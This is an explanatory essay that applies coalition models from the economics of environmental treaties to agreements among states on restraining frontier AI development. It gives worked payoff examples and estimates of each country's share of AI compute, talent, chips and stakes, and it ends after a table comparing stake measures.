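# Which agreements hold among unequal states when a few control frontier AI

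## Why agreements between states must enforce themselves

Economists use coalition models, a branch of game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), to work out which states would join an agreement, and stay in it, when no outside authority can compel them. Most of the models grew out of research on pollution treaties in the early 1990s, but the same question arises whenever an action burdens the state that takes it and benefits every state. Slowing or limiting the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is such an action if the dangers would reach every state, wherever the AI came from. Environmental economists call the action abatement, but restraint is a better word once the subject includes AI.

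Left to themselves, states supply too little restraint. Each state bears the full cost of its own restraint but receives only a share of the benefit, so it does much less than would be best for the world as a whole. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives an example with ten identical countries and invented payoffs (benefit minus cost). When each country considers only its own interest, it restrains by 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten chose the amount that is best for the group, each would restrain by 400 units and get 20,000. But a country would do better still by going back to 40 units while the other nine cooperated, which would give it 32,600. Economists call this free riding.

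Within a country, people usually rely on contracts that a court will enforce. Between countries, as Barrett points out, an injured state can take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept punishment if the Court finds against it. A treaty among sovereign states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it even though nobody can force it to. States still sign many treaties. The FAO report counts more than 140 on the environment, and about 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992. Barrett worries that a treaty with so many signatories may only commit them to what they would have done anyway.

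An agreement can fail because a state signs and then breaks it, or because the state never signs. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) argues that refusal to sign is the main constraint. Under the norms of international law, states must keep the treaties they sign but need not sign any, and this freedom to stay out is central to sovereignty. He also shows that, in the simplest models, a treaty that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating, provided the other members notice, because the most harm a cheating member can do is to behave as if it had left. The coalition literature therefore concentrates on whether states would join and stay.

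### The membership game

*International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) describes the two-stage game that most of this literature uses. First, all states simultaneously decide whether to sign a single agreement. Then they choose how much restraint to exercise. The signatories, called the coalition, jointly choose the restraint that maximizes their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. Because states can foresee the second stage when deciding whether to sign, economists solve the game backwards by first calculating the payoffs for each coalition that might form and then determining which coalitions would hold together.

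In this game, the number of members rather than bargaining determines how strict the agreement is. A coalition weighs the benefit to all its members when it decides how much each should do, so every member does more when a state joins and less when one leaves. That cutback is the only penalty for leaving. It is mild, but Barrett stresses that it is credible, because once a state has left, doing less is best for the remaining members.

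The test for whether a group holds came from the study of cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry of identical firms in which some restrict their output to push up the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, but a member that leaves lowers the price at which it will then sell, so leaving may not pay. They called a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving while the others stayed, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel always passes both tests, because firms can join a cartel of one until joining no longer pays or no outsiders remain. In their example, the cartel stops growing at three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

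Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied these two conditions to states. The parallel is close, since an outsider breathes the cleaner air without cleaning up, much as a firm outside the cartel enjoys the high price without restricting its output. Carraro and Siniscalco also required profitability, meaning that each member must do better than it would if no state cooperated. This is much easier to meet than internal stability, because a state usually does far better as a free rider than it would without any agreement. They concluded that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

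### Why a third state stays and a fourth leaves

Barrett's ten-country example shows how small the fraction can be. The fourth column below gives the payoff each member would get by leaving, which is what an outsider gets when the coalition is one state smaller.

| States in the agreement | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
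| 0 | – | 3,800 | – | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 3,800 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 4,600 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 6,200 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 8,600 | 94,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 32,600 | 200,000 |

One step of restraint is 40 units, the amount a country would do on its own. Each member of a coalition does as many steps as the coalition has members. Suppose one of three members leaves. It drops to one step and the other two drop to two each, so the world loses four steps of restraint. The leaver's share of that loss is 1,600. Cost rises with the square of effort, so three steps cost 1,800 and one step costs 200, and leaving saves 1,600. The loss equals the saving, so the third member is indifferent between leaving and staying, and economists usually assume that it stays.

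If one of four members leaves, its own restraint falls by three steps and that of the other three by one step each. It loses 2,400 in benefits but saves 3,000, so it is better off leaving. Larger coalitions are even less stable, because the loss from leaving grows linearly with the number of members while the saving grows with its square. The agreement that holds has three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

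The number of states that will hold an agreement together depends on the version of the model. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) proves that it is three for identical states when each further unit of restraint is worth the same as the last. For cases where damage grows faster than pollution, *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018) reports from earlier work that at most two states hold together if all states choose at the same time, and at most four if the coalition moves first and the outsiders respond. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this research and gives two to four as the typical outcome for identical states without extra incentives.

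Other versions allow bigger coalitions. In one from the FAO report, anywhere from no states to all states sign, depending on the costs and benefits. But Barrett found that when there are many states, a large share sign only if full cooperation would hardly improve on no cooperation. Agreements therefore achieve least where they are most needed, which is called the paradox of cooperation.

His 1998 paper shows the reason with a simple model in which each state either restrains or does not. Suppose all of the world's 200 or so states restrain and one considers leaving. Only the prospect that the other 199 would then stop restraining can deter it. They would stop only if 199 states restraining together were no better off than 199 states doing nothing. In that case, each member of the 200-state treaty gains no more than one state's restraint is worth to it, so the treaty was never worth much.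 Where cooperation is worth a great deal, the 199 would keep restraining, so the one considering leaving would leave, knowing they would continue.

The only penalty in the basic model is the cutback in restraint, but real treaties can have others. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol, the nearly universal treaty on ozone-depleting substances, uses trade sanctions between members and non-members to deter free riding. The Kyoto Protocol on climate had nothing comparable. The small numbers are best read as what states would do if they could influence each other only by changing their own restraint.

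### What the others do after an exit

All of these results assume that when one state leaves, the others stay. The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens instead assume that the others stop cooperating and each acts alone. They work in cooperative game theory, which starts from the agreement that is best for all states together and asks whether any state or group of states could do better by breaking away. The core is the set of agreements from which none could. Whether any such agreement exists depends on how a breakaway group expects the remaining states to respond. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) defends the version of the core based on their assumption, called the gamma-core. *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1994) had proved that under such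 an assumption the core contains an agreement. If states differ, that agreement may need payments among them.

In the ten-country example, the grand coalition, which includes all states, then holds easily. A country that leaves alone gets 3,800 instead of 20,000. Even nine countries acting together, with the tenth on its own, get only 16,600 each. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, describes the two camps as holding a pessimistic thesis, that stable coalitions are small, and an optimistic thesis, that the grand coalition is stable. Finus and McGinty trace the difference to the penalty for leaving, which is weakest if the others stay together and harshest if they all break up.

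The threat to disband after one exit is hard to believe. The nine remaining countries would get 16,600 each if they carried on and 3,800 if they disbanded, so each would have to give up 12,800 to punish a country that has already left. Grabisch and colleagues mention two real withdrawals, Canada's from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States' from the Paris Agreement, and neither treaty dissolved. States could write a break-up clause into a treaty, and Carraro and Siniscalco cite the Maastricht treaty as an example, but the members would still have to want to carry it out.

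Chander and Tulkens fairly object that the rival test does not explain how coalitions form, and that it has led its users to report how many states sign but not what happens to the environment.

An intermediate assumption, which Grabisch and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, is that a state thinking of leaving works out who would follow. Under this assumption, a coalition of five would hold in Barrett's example. If one member left, another would gain by leaving the remaining four, and the first to leave would get 6,200 outside a coalition of three, down from 7,000 as a member. Internal stability is therefore a cautious test. If no state wants to leave when the others would stay, none will want to leave when its exit would set off more exits, because every further exit makes an outsider worse off.

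### Who joins, when states differ

Among identical states it makes no difference which ones sign, so the model only has to predict how many do. Barrett noted in his FAO report that the model doesn't explain how any particular three end up inside, since every country would rather be one of the outsiders. He thought that differences among countries would ease this problem, because some gain more than others from joining, but he warned that several different groups might then be stable.

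Differences among members create another difficulty. Barrett's 1998 paper sets out to prove the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only small groups sustain full cooperation. Olson also remarked, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that in such groups the small tend to exploit the great. A member with a large share of the benefit has reason to provide much of the common good by itself. The small members then already have more of it than they would have provided for themselves, so they contribute little or nothing. Olson's great members are those with the most to gain, who are not necessarily those most able to act. A country might have much to lose from dangerous AI but almost no AI development of its own to restrain.

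The cartel argument that guarantees a stable group also fails when states differ. It assumes identical firms, so if one more firm gains by joining, every member of the enlarged cartel gains by staying. Among unequal states, a newcomer may gain by joining while an existing member no longer gains by staying. A large state may leave, for example, because the agreement now requires it to do much more for the sake of a small one. Three states might also form a stable agreement but have almost nothing to restrain. So it matters which states would sign, and whether they include the ones whose restraint makes the difference.

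## Describing each state's stake and capacity

To predict which states would sign, an analyst needs a payoff for each state that shows how it differs from the others. Finus and McGinty use about the simplest one that will do:

payoff = αbQ − βcq²/2

The state receives the part before the minus sign as a benefit and bears the part after it as a cost.

- q is the state's own restraint, and Q is the restraint of all states added together.
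- b is what one more unit of restraint is worth to the whole world.
- α is the state's stake, meaning its share of that worth. The stakes of all states add up to 1.
- c sets the general level of costs and is the same for every state.
- β is the state's own cost parameter. The higher it is, the faster the state's costs climb as it restrains more.

The benefit depends on Q, but the cost depends only on q. One more unit costs the state βcq, which rises in proportion to q from zero, so every state can do a little at almost no cost.

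Capacity, k = 1/β, is often easier to think about than β. It is how much restraint a state can supply before the next unit costs more than a given amount. If c is 1, a state with a capacity of 75 can supply 75 units before the next one costs more than 1, while a state with a capacity of 2 can supply only 2. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applies this to space debris, where restraint means taking a satellite out of orbit at the end of its working life. The paper assumes that a country starts with the satellites that are cheapest to remove and that the cost rises steadily to $1 million for the last one, so a country's capacity is the number of satellites it launches. By the same reasoning, a country with a large AI industry has a high capacity because it has many projects it could slow or drop, while a country that only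 buys AI from abroad has hardly any.

### Restraint outside and inside an agreement

A state outside any agreement increases its restraint, q, until its own marginal benefit, αb, equals its own marginal cost, βcq, which gives q = αb/βc. For Barrett's ten countries, α = 0.1, b = 100 and βc = 0.25, so each restrains by 10/0.25 = 40 units. The formula doesn't depend on what other states do, so an outsider restrains by the same amount whatever the others agree.

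Each coalition member counts the other members' benefits as well as its own, so it adds restraint until the last unit costs it b times the sum of the members' stakes. Each member's restraint is therefore q = b × (summed stakes)/βc. When all ten of Barrett's countries join, the stakes sum to 1 and each country restrains by 100/0.25 = 400 units.

In an invented example, five states, A to E, have capacities of 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2. Each has a stake of 0.2 for now, and b and c are both 1. On its own, A would restrain by 15 units and B by 3. If the two sign an agreement, each counts both stakes, 0.4 in total, so A restrains by 30 and B by 6. They benefit equally, but A restrains five times as much because it has five times the capacity.

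This is the cheapest way for them to produce 36 units, since the last unit costs each of them the same 0.4. If each produced 18, the total cost would be 12.96 instead of 7.2, because B would produce units that A could produce at lower cost. A coalition that maximizes its joint payoff divides the work to minimize total cost, regardless of who benefits.

Signing multiplies a state's restraint by the ratio of the members' combined stakes to its own. The members with the smallest stakes therefore increase their restraint by the largest proportion, although the amount may still be small. Mason (2019), in *On Climate Agreements with Asymmetric Countries*, derives a similar pattern from a model of emissions over time, in which large countries cut by a larger amount and small countries by a larger proportion. In the experimental data he analyzed, small countries did not behave as predicted, and large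 countries bore most of the burden.

With b and c at 1, a newcomer raises the world's restraint by its own capacity times the existing members' stakes, plus its own stake times their capacity. When B joins A, the world gains 3 units of restraint from B and 15 from A. If E joined A instead, the gain would be 15.4 units. E has almost nothing to restrain, but A would take E's interests into account. States with a small stake and a small capacity add little. Pavlova and de Zeeuw's *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* describes the climate equivalent as countries that gain a lot from emitting, suffer little from the damage, and hardly contribute to the common good when they join.

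### When further restraint is worth less

In Finus and McGinty's form, every unit of restraint is worth the same. *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty 2007) had already extended Barrett's model to any number of unequal states, with each state's benefit given by αb(aQ − Q²/2). One more unit is then worth b(a − Q) to the world, which falls as total restraint Q grows and reaches zero when Q equals a. Costs have the same shape as before.

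An outsider now restrains by αb(a − Q)/βc. If the members of an agreement restrain more, Q rises, a further unit of restraint is worth less to the outsider, and the outsider restrains less. Climate economists call this leakage.

Leakage, where outsiders restrain less because others have signed, is a serious problem for an agreement that leaves out the leader but a minor one for an agreement among the leaders. In the five-state example with equal stakes, let a be 100 and b be 0.01, so that the first unit of restraint is worth 1 to the world and the hundredth almost nothing. Without an agreement, A restrains by 12.5 units and the other four by 4.2 between them. If those four sign without A, they raise their restraint to 13.1 and A lowers its own to 11.3, which cancels 13 per cent of the increase. If A's stake were 0.75, it would cancel 36 per cent. If A and B sign and the three smallest states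 stay out, the outsiders cancel only 2 per cent.

McGinty also lets the coalition move first. The coalition commits to an amount of restraint knowing that outsiders will respond by restraining less, so it values each unit somewhat less and restrains less itself. A state that commits first on its own restrains less than it would without any commitment. In the example, A would restrain by 12.0 units instead of 12.5, and the others would make up part of the difference. Gelves and McGinty (2016), in *International environmental agreements with consistent conjectures*, let every state anticipate how the others will react, and find that restraint without an agreement is then lower than the usual calculation suggests.

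In the linear form, moving first makes no difference, because outsiders do not respond. Finus and McGinty chose this form because it gives exact formulas for every coalition. They strongly believe their qualitative results would carry over to other payoff functions, but they do not prove it. Singer and Musacchio use McGinty's form but set the parameter b so close to zero that benefits are almost linear, and the outsiders in their simulation do not cut back. For AI, which form fits depends on how the danger builds up. The linear form is a fair description if each dangerous project adds about the same risk. McGinty's fits better if stopping the worst few projects would remove most of the danger.

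### Stakes and capacity in different hands

States can differ in stake, capacity or both, and the state with the most of one may have little of the other. Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, illustrates this with climate change. Poor countries expect the worst damage because their economies depend on farming, fishing and forests, while some rich countries might gain slightly from moderate warming. Costs differ even more. Colmer cites a 1998 estimate that the cost of cutting emissions climbs more than ten times as fast in Japan as in the United States, and more than fifty times as fast as in China. Japan had little capacity left to cut emissions because it had already made the cheap improvements.

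On Colmer's account, then, developing countries have both the larger stakes and the larger capacity. Finus and McGinty agree with him about the costs, but they expect industrialized countries to have the larger stakes because those countries place more weight on reducing emissions than most developing countries do. They disagree because Colmer measures a country's stake by the damage it will suffer, whereas Finus and McGinty also count a stake as large if the country merely perceives the damage to be large. Since the models predict what governments will choose, the formula should use the perceived stake. A government that controls most of the world's frontier AI development but doubts the danger therefore has a small stake, even if its people could lose a great deal.

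In their space debris study, Singer and Musacchio assume that a state's stake is proportional to its capacity. They give each of twelve spacefaring nations a share of the benefit equal to its share of launches, reasoning that the nation with the most satellites in orbit has the most to lose from collisions. The largest nation has about a third of both the benefit and the launches.

### Does inequality raise the gain from cooperation?

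Finus and McGinty compare full cooperation with no cooperation in a series of three-state cases, five of which are in the table. In every unequal case but the last, two states each have about 0.013 of the stake and the third has about 0.973. In the last row, the two low-cost states split nearly all of the stake. The gain columns give the difference between full and no cooperation, and the last three columns follow from the same parameters.

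| Case | Gain in restraint | Gain in payoff | Total capacity | Gain in restraint per 100 units of capacity | Gain in payoff per 100 units of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equal | 6 | 4 | 9 | 67 | 44 |
| Unequal stakes only | 6 | 5.8 | 9 | 67 | 65 |
| Unequal costs only | 101 | 67 | 151 | 67 | 44 |
| Large stake where costs are high | 148 | 146 | 151 | 98 | 97 |
| Large stakes where costs are low | 77 | 40 | 151 | 51 | 26 |

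Restraint is measured in units of b/c and payoff in units of b²/2c. The paper lists a payoff gain of 5.48 for unequal stakes, but its formula gives 5.84, so two digits were probably swapped.

Finus and McGinty conclude that unequal costs alone can raise the gain enormously, while unequal stakes alone hardly matter. The second and third columns support this. Unequal costs raise the gain about seventeenfold, while unequal stakes leave the gain in restraint at 6 and add less than 2 to the gain in payoff.

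Much of this, however, follows from how the parameters are set. The three cost parameters add up to 1 in every case, and capacity is the inverse of the cost parameter. When the parameters of two states fall from 0.333 to 0.013, each state's capacity rises from 3 to 75. The third state's parameter rises to 0.973, but its capacity falls only from 3 to 1. Total capacity therefore rises from 9 to 151, also about seventeenfold. This added capacity for restraint accounts for the whole difference between the first row and the third.

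Finus and McGinty correctly note that the ratio of the gain in an unequal case to the gain in the equal one does not depend on the parameters' sum, since halving every parameter in both cases doubles both gains. But the comparison still requires the two cases to have the same sum, and one could instead give them the same total capacity. Their choice suits a question about what happens when some countries discover cheaper ways to restrain. For the question of what happens when a few states hold most of the world's AI development, it makes more sense to fix total capacity and vary who has it.

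When total capacity is fixed, unequal capacity alone doesn't change how much states gain from cooperating. Unequal stakes alone now matter more, because without an agreement the state with the large stake does nearly all the restraining, though it finds this hard and the others could easily do more. The gains depend most on whether the states with large stakes also have the most capacity. They are largest when the states that could restrain easily have little reason to do so.

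### Five states without an agreement

The five-state example holds total capacity at 100 and varies only the stakes. The stakes can be equal (0.2 each), proportional to capacity (0.75, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02) or mixed (0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15). When b and c are both 1, the restraint of a state outside an agreement equals its stake times its capacity.

| State | Capacity | Alone, equal stakes | Alone, mixed stakes | Alone, proportional stakes | Full cooperation |
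|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 15 | 22.5 | 56.25 | 75 |
| B | 15 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Total restraint | 100 | 20 | 27.25 | 58.88 | 100 |
| World payoff | | 18 | 23.4 | 37.6 | 50 |

Full cooperation is the same under all three sets of stakes, because the stakes always sum to 1 and every state restrains up to its capacity. Without an agreement, the world achieves a fifth of the restraint that would be best for it when stakes are equal. With proportional stakes it achieves almost three fifths, and A alone supplies more than 95 per cent of that. A leader whose stake matches its capacity already does much by itself, so an agreement has less to add. Full cooperation would raise the world's payoff by 32 with equal stakes but by only 12.4 with proportional stakes.

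When stakes are proportional to capacity, the fraction of full restraint that states achieve alone is the sum of their squared shares, which competition authorities call the Herfindahl index and use to measure market concentration. The sum is 0.59 in the five-state example. It is only 0.19 for the launch shares of Singer and Musacchio's twelve nations, whose stakes are also proportional to capacity but much less concentrated. A leader's self-interest can therefore replace an agreement only if the leader dominates both capacity and stakes.

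Full cooperation also distributes the gains differently in each case. With equal stakes, A would give up 37.5 for a benefit of 20 and end at −17.5, compared with 2.5 if nobody cooperated, while the other four would all gain. With proportional stakes, A would rise from 23.1 to 37.5 and each of the others would be worse off than with no agreement. B, for example, would fall from 8.7 to 7.5, because A was already doing most of what B wanted without B giving up anything for it.

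## Estimating who holds frontier AI capability and who has most at stake

To apply the payoff function to AI, an analyst has to estimate each state's capacity and stake. Capacity is easier to estimate because developing and running the most capable models, known as frontier AI, takes enormous amounts of compute (the processing power of specialized chips), and the chips leave traces in customs records and company accounts. A state with little compute has little dangerous development to slow or stop.

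### Compute by location, owner and user

Some counts assign computing power to the country where the chips are, and others to the country of the company that owns them. Pilz and colleagues (2025) counted by location in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the combined performance of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, also counted by location and got nearly the same result for May 2025, with very small shares for Germany, Japan and France.

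Both datasets depend on finding individual machines, which is hard in China. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but they were unsure whether this peak was real or a result of limited data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's figures for China as lower bounds.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, gives a newer count based on shipments instead of machines. Epoch used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. About 72 per cent of the compute went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. According to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022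 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the compute, because its chips were weaker.

Data center counts also go by location, but they are a cruder guide to compute because they ignore the capacity of each site. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch's list of the largest AI sites is more useful, although *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) estimates that it covers only about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 sites are in China. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

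Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI compute by allocating chipmakers' sales to their buyers. Epoch calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American, so the United States' share by owner is at least that high. It is probably higher than the country's share by location, because these companies often build data centres abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures Epoch's data by the power the chips draw, gives China a share by owner of about 11 per cent.

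Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates separately that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (a common yardstick for AI chips) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. If smuggled chips still make up a third, China's share by owner is closer to 16 per cent than 11 per cent.

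Neither kind of count credits compute to its users. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Epoch assigns it to the cloud companies that own it. This hardly matters for comparisons within one country, but it affects comparisons between countries because Chinese developers rent compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) estimates that about a fifth of China's compute is in foreign data centers, or a third if only clusters good enough to train the most advanced models count. These estimates are very uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share above a third. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published that month, estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents and warned that the figure might be right only to within an order of magnitude.

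The right count for the model depends on which government could restrain the compute. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the positions a country's firms hold in the AI supply chain from the activities on its territory. Swiss firms hold nine positions but Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnam's firms hold one and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link alone establishes government control. A host government can cut a data center's power, and the owner's government can give the company orders. A government further up the chain may be able to restrain the compute as much as either. The United States, for example, can limit compute that it neither hosts nor owns, because in November 2026 its Commerce Department began to require a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than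 about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

Planned projects will widen the gap between counts of compute by location and by owner. Epoch's list of clusters includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati firm would build and operate with several US companies. The compute would be in the UAE, but American companies may own much of it.

### Researchers, developers and chipmakers

Talent is much less concentrated than compute. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China track researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* summarizes their results for 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference. About 4,100 (40 per cent) now work in China and 3,500 (34 per cent) in the United States, which was well ahead in 2022. China trained 97 per cent of its researchers and the United States only 34 per cent, so the American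 position depends on researchers continuing to arrive. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

The AI Index gives a very different count. It found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to The Indian Express' *India has 50K-strong AI talent pool but leads world in net outflows* (2026). The index probably misses many people in China, which is not in the top three even though its researchers wrote 23.2 per cent of the world's AI publications, according to The Next Web (2026). The Carnegie China count is the better guide to the two leaders, though it too depends on researchers keeping public profiles of their education and jobs.

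The developers of leading models are nearly all American or Chinese. American companies produced 50 of the notable models of 2025 and Chinese companies 30, up from 15 the year before. Keynes writes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* that one of the top 64 language models is European. Such lists include models well below the frontier. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), for instance, covers any model that cost a few hundred thousand dollars or more to train. Weighting models by training compute removes most of this problem, and Poleg's chart of Epoch's data, weighted this way, shows almost nothing for countries other than the United States and China.

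The concentration is greatest among the firms that make the chips, but they are in different countries. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, which is undated, puts the American share of chip design at 85 per cent and the Chinese share at 5 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The AI Index also reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. China's own production is small. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

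Taiwan and the Netherlands don't fit the payoff function well. The function adds up each state's restraint, so a state that accounts for 1 per cent of AI development can remove at most 1 per cent of the danger. But a government that could stop chip production or the sale of lithography machines could slow everyone, even if it hosted hardly any AI development. Its power is greatest when chips are scarce, as they are now. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has become the binding constraint on how fast companies can add compute. If so, each chip that TSMC does not make reduces the total supply. An analyst could give Taiwan a large capacity to reflect this, but the function assumes that a state bears the losses from its own restraint, whereas most of the losses from Taiwan's restraint would fall on the chips'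 buyers.

### How far behind the followers are

The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. Stanford HAI puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

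Heffernan cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads China by about six and a half months. The institute calculated that an American training compute advantage of about sixteen to one would by itself give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling of the ratio adds only a little over three months before distillation, so even a large compute advantage would give a modest lead.

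The lag may be longer for the abilities that worry governments most. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found it performed significantly below the most recent American frontier models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so anyone with enough chips can run it. A state with hardly any compute of its own can therefore get access to a model some months behind the frontier, and restraint by the leaders does not remove models already in circulation.

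This weakens the case for inferring a state's capacity directly from its compute. If the danger comes from the total amount of frontier development, a state with a tenth of the compute accounts for about a tenth of the danger. But if the danger comes from any developer reaching a certain level of capability, a follower half a year behind matters far more than its share of compute suggests. Distillation has the opposite effect, because a leader that slowed down or stopped offering its best models to the public would leave its followers with less to copy, which would slow them somewhat too.

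### Concentration, with and without allies

For Epoch's count of October 2026, the Herfindahl index (the sum of squared shares) is between about 0.53 and 0.56. The United States, with 72 per cent, and China, with 10 per cent, together contribute 0.53. The remaining 18 per cent adds almost nothing if many states hold it, and 0.03 if one state does.

| States and blocs | Leader's share | China's share | Everyone else's share | Sum of squared shares |
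|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72 | 10 | 18 | 0.53–0.56 |
| United States and EU as one bloc | 77 | 10 | 13 | 0.60–0.62 |
| United States and all states except China as one bloc | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Five-state example | 75 | 15 (state B) | 10 | 0.59 |

The second row assumes that the European Union (EU) holds 5 per cent, the upper end of the estimate in *Estimated AI computing power, by country* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG. The third row sets an upper limit, though no actual alliance resembles it.

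Counting allies as one bloc makes sense only if they would decide together whether to restrain AI development. An analyst who counts the United States and the EU as one state is therefore assuming that they already have an agreement on restraint and that it holds. Allies often cooperate on chips without cooperating on restraint. Selling each other processors, or jointly refusing to sell them to China, gives no ally a reason to slow its own development for another's sake.

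The five-state example was invented, but its distribution is close to the real one. MUFG's chart, which draws on Epoch and the Federal Reserve, puts the United States at 75 per cent, China at 15, the EU below 5 and everyone else at 5. State A is therefore a fair stand-in for the United States, though its share may be slightly small if the recent trend continues. State B's 15 per cent is at the high end for China. It is above the 10 per cent in the count by shipments but about right if smuggled chips are included.

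The example's small states match the data less well. C, D and E hold 10 per cent between them, whereas in Epoch's October count the states other than the United States and China hold 18 per cent, split among many of them. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India at 1.6 per cent in a Hindi explainer that draws partly on Epoch. For the training of frontier models alone, the share held by these other states is close to zero, and the example should have two states.

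These shares can also change. In a 2026 report on compute, the Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because limits on power supply, permits and political support are tightening in the United States, while China mobilizes and Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Recent figures show the lead growing so far, but an agreement that holds under today's capacities might not hold under the capacities of 2030.

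### Who has most at stake

Nobody measures stakes directly. A danger that has never happened has left no record of damage from which to estimate them, so analysts have to use a proxy.

Population is the simplest candidate for measuring a state's stake, if a catastrophe would threaten everyone equally. India then has roughly 18 per cent of the total, China 17, the EU 6 and the United States 4. The other obvious measure is share of world output. At market exchange rates, the United States has about 26 per cent, the EU 18 and China 17.

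Economic output suits the payoff function better than population does, because the function weighs benefits against costs in the same unit. A government will pay more to reduce a risk to its citizens' lives if their incomes are higher, so countries with different incomes will spend different amounts to avoid the same risk. Population is more relevant to an argument about who ought to have a say.

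The table uses three sets of stakes in the formula for a state outside an agreement, which is stake times capacity. Capacities come from Epoch's October count, with 5 for the EU and the remaining 13 spread among many smaller holders, including 1.6 for India. The best amount of restraint for the world is 100 in every row.

| What stands in for the stake | United States | China | EU | Sum of squared stakes | Restraint without an agreement |
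|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 53 |
| Share of world output | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 22 |
| Share of world population | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 5 |

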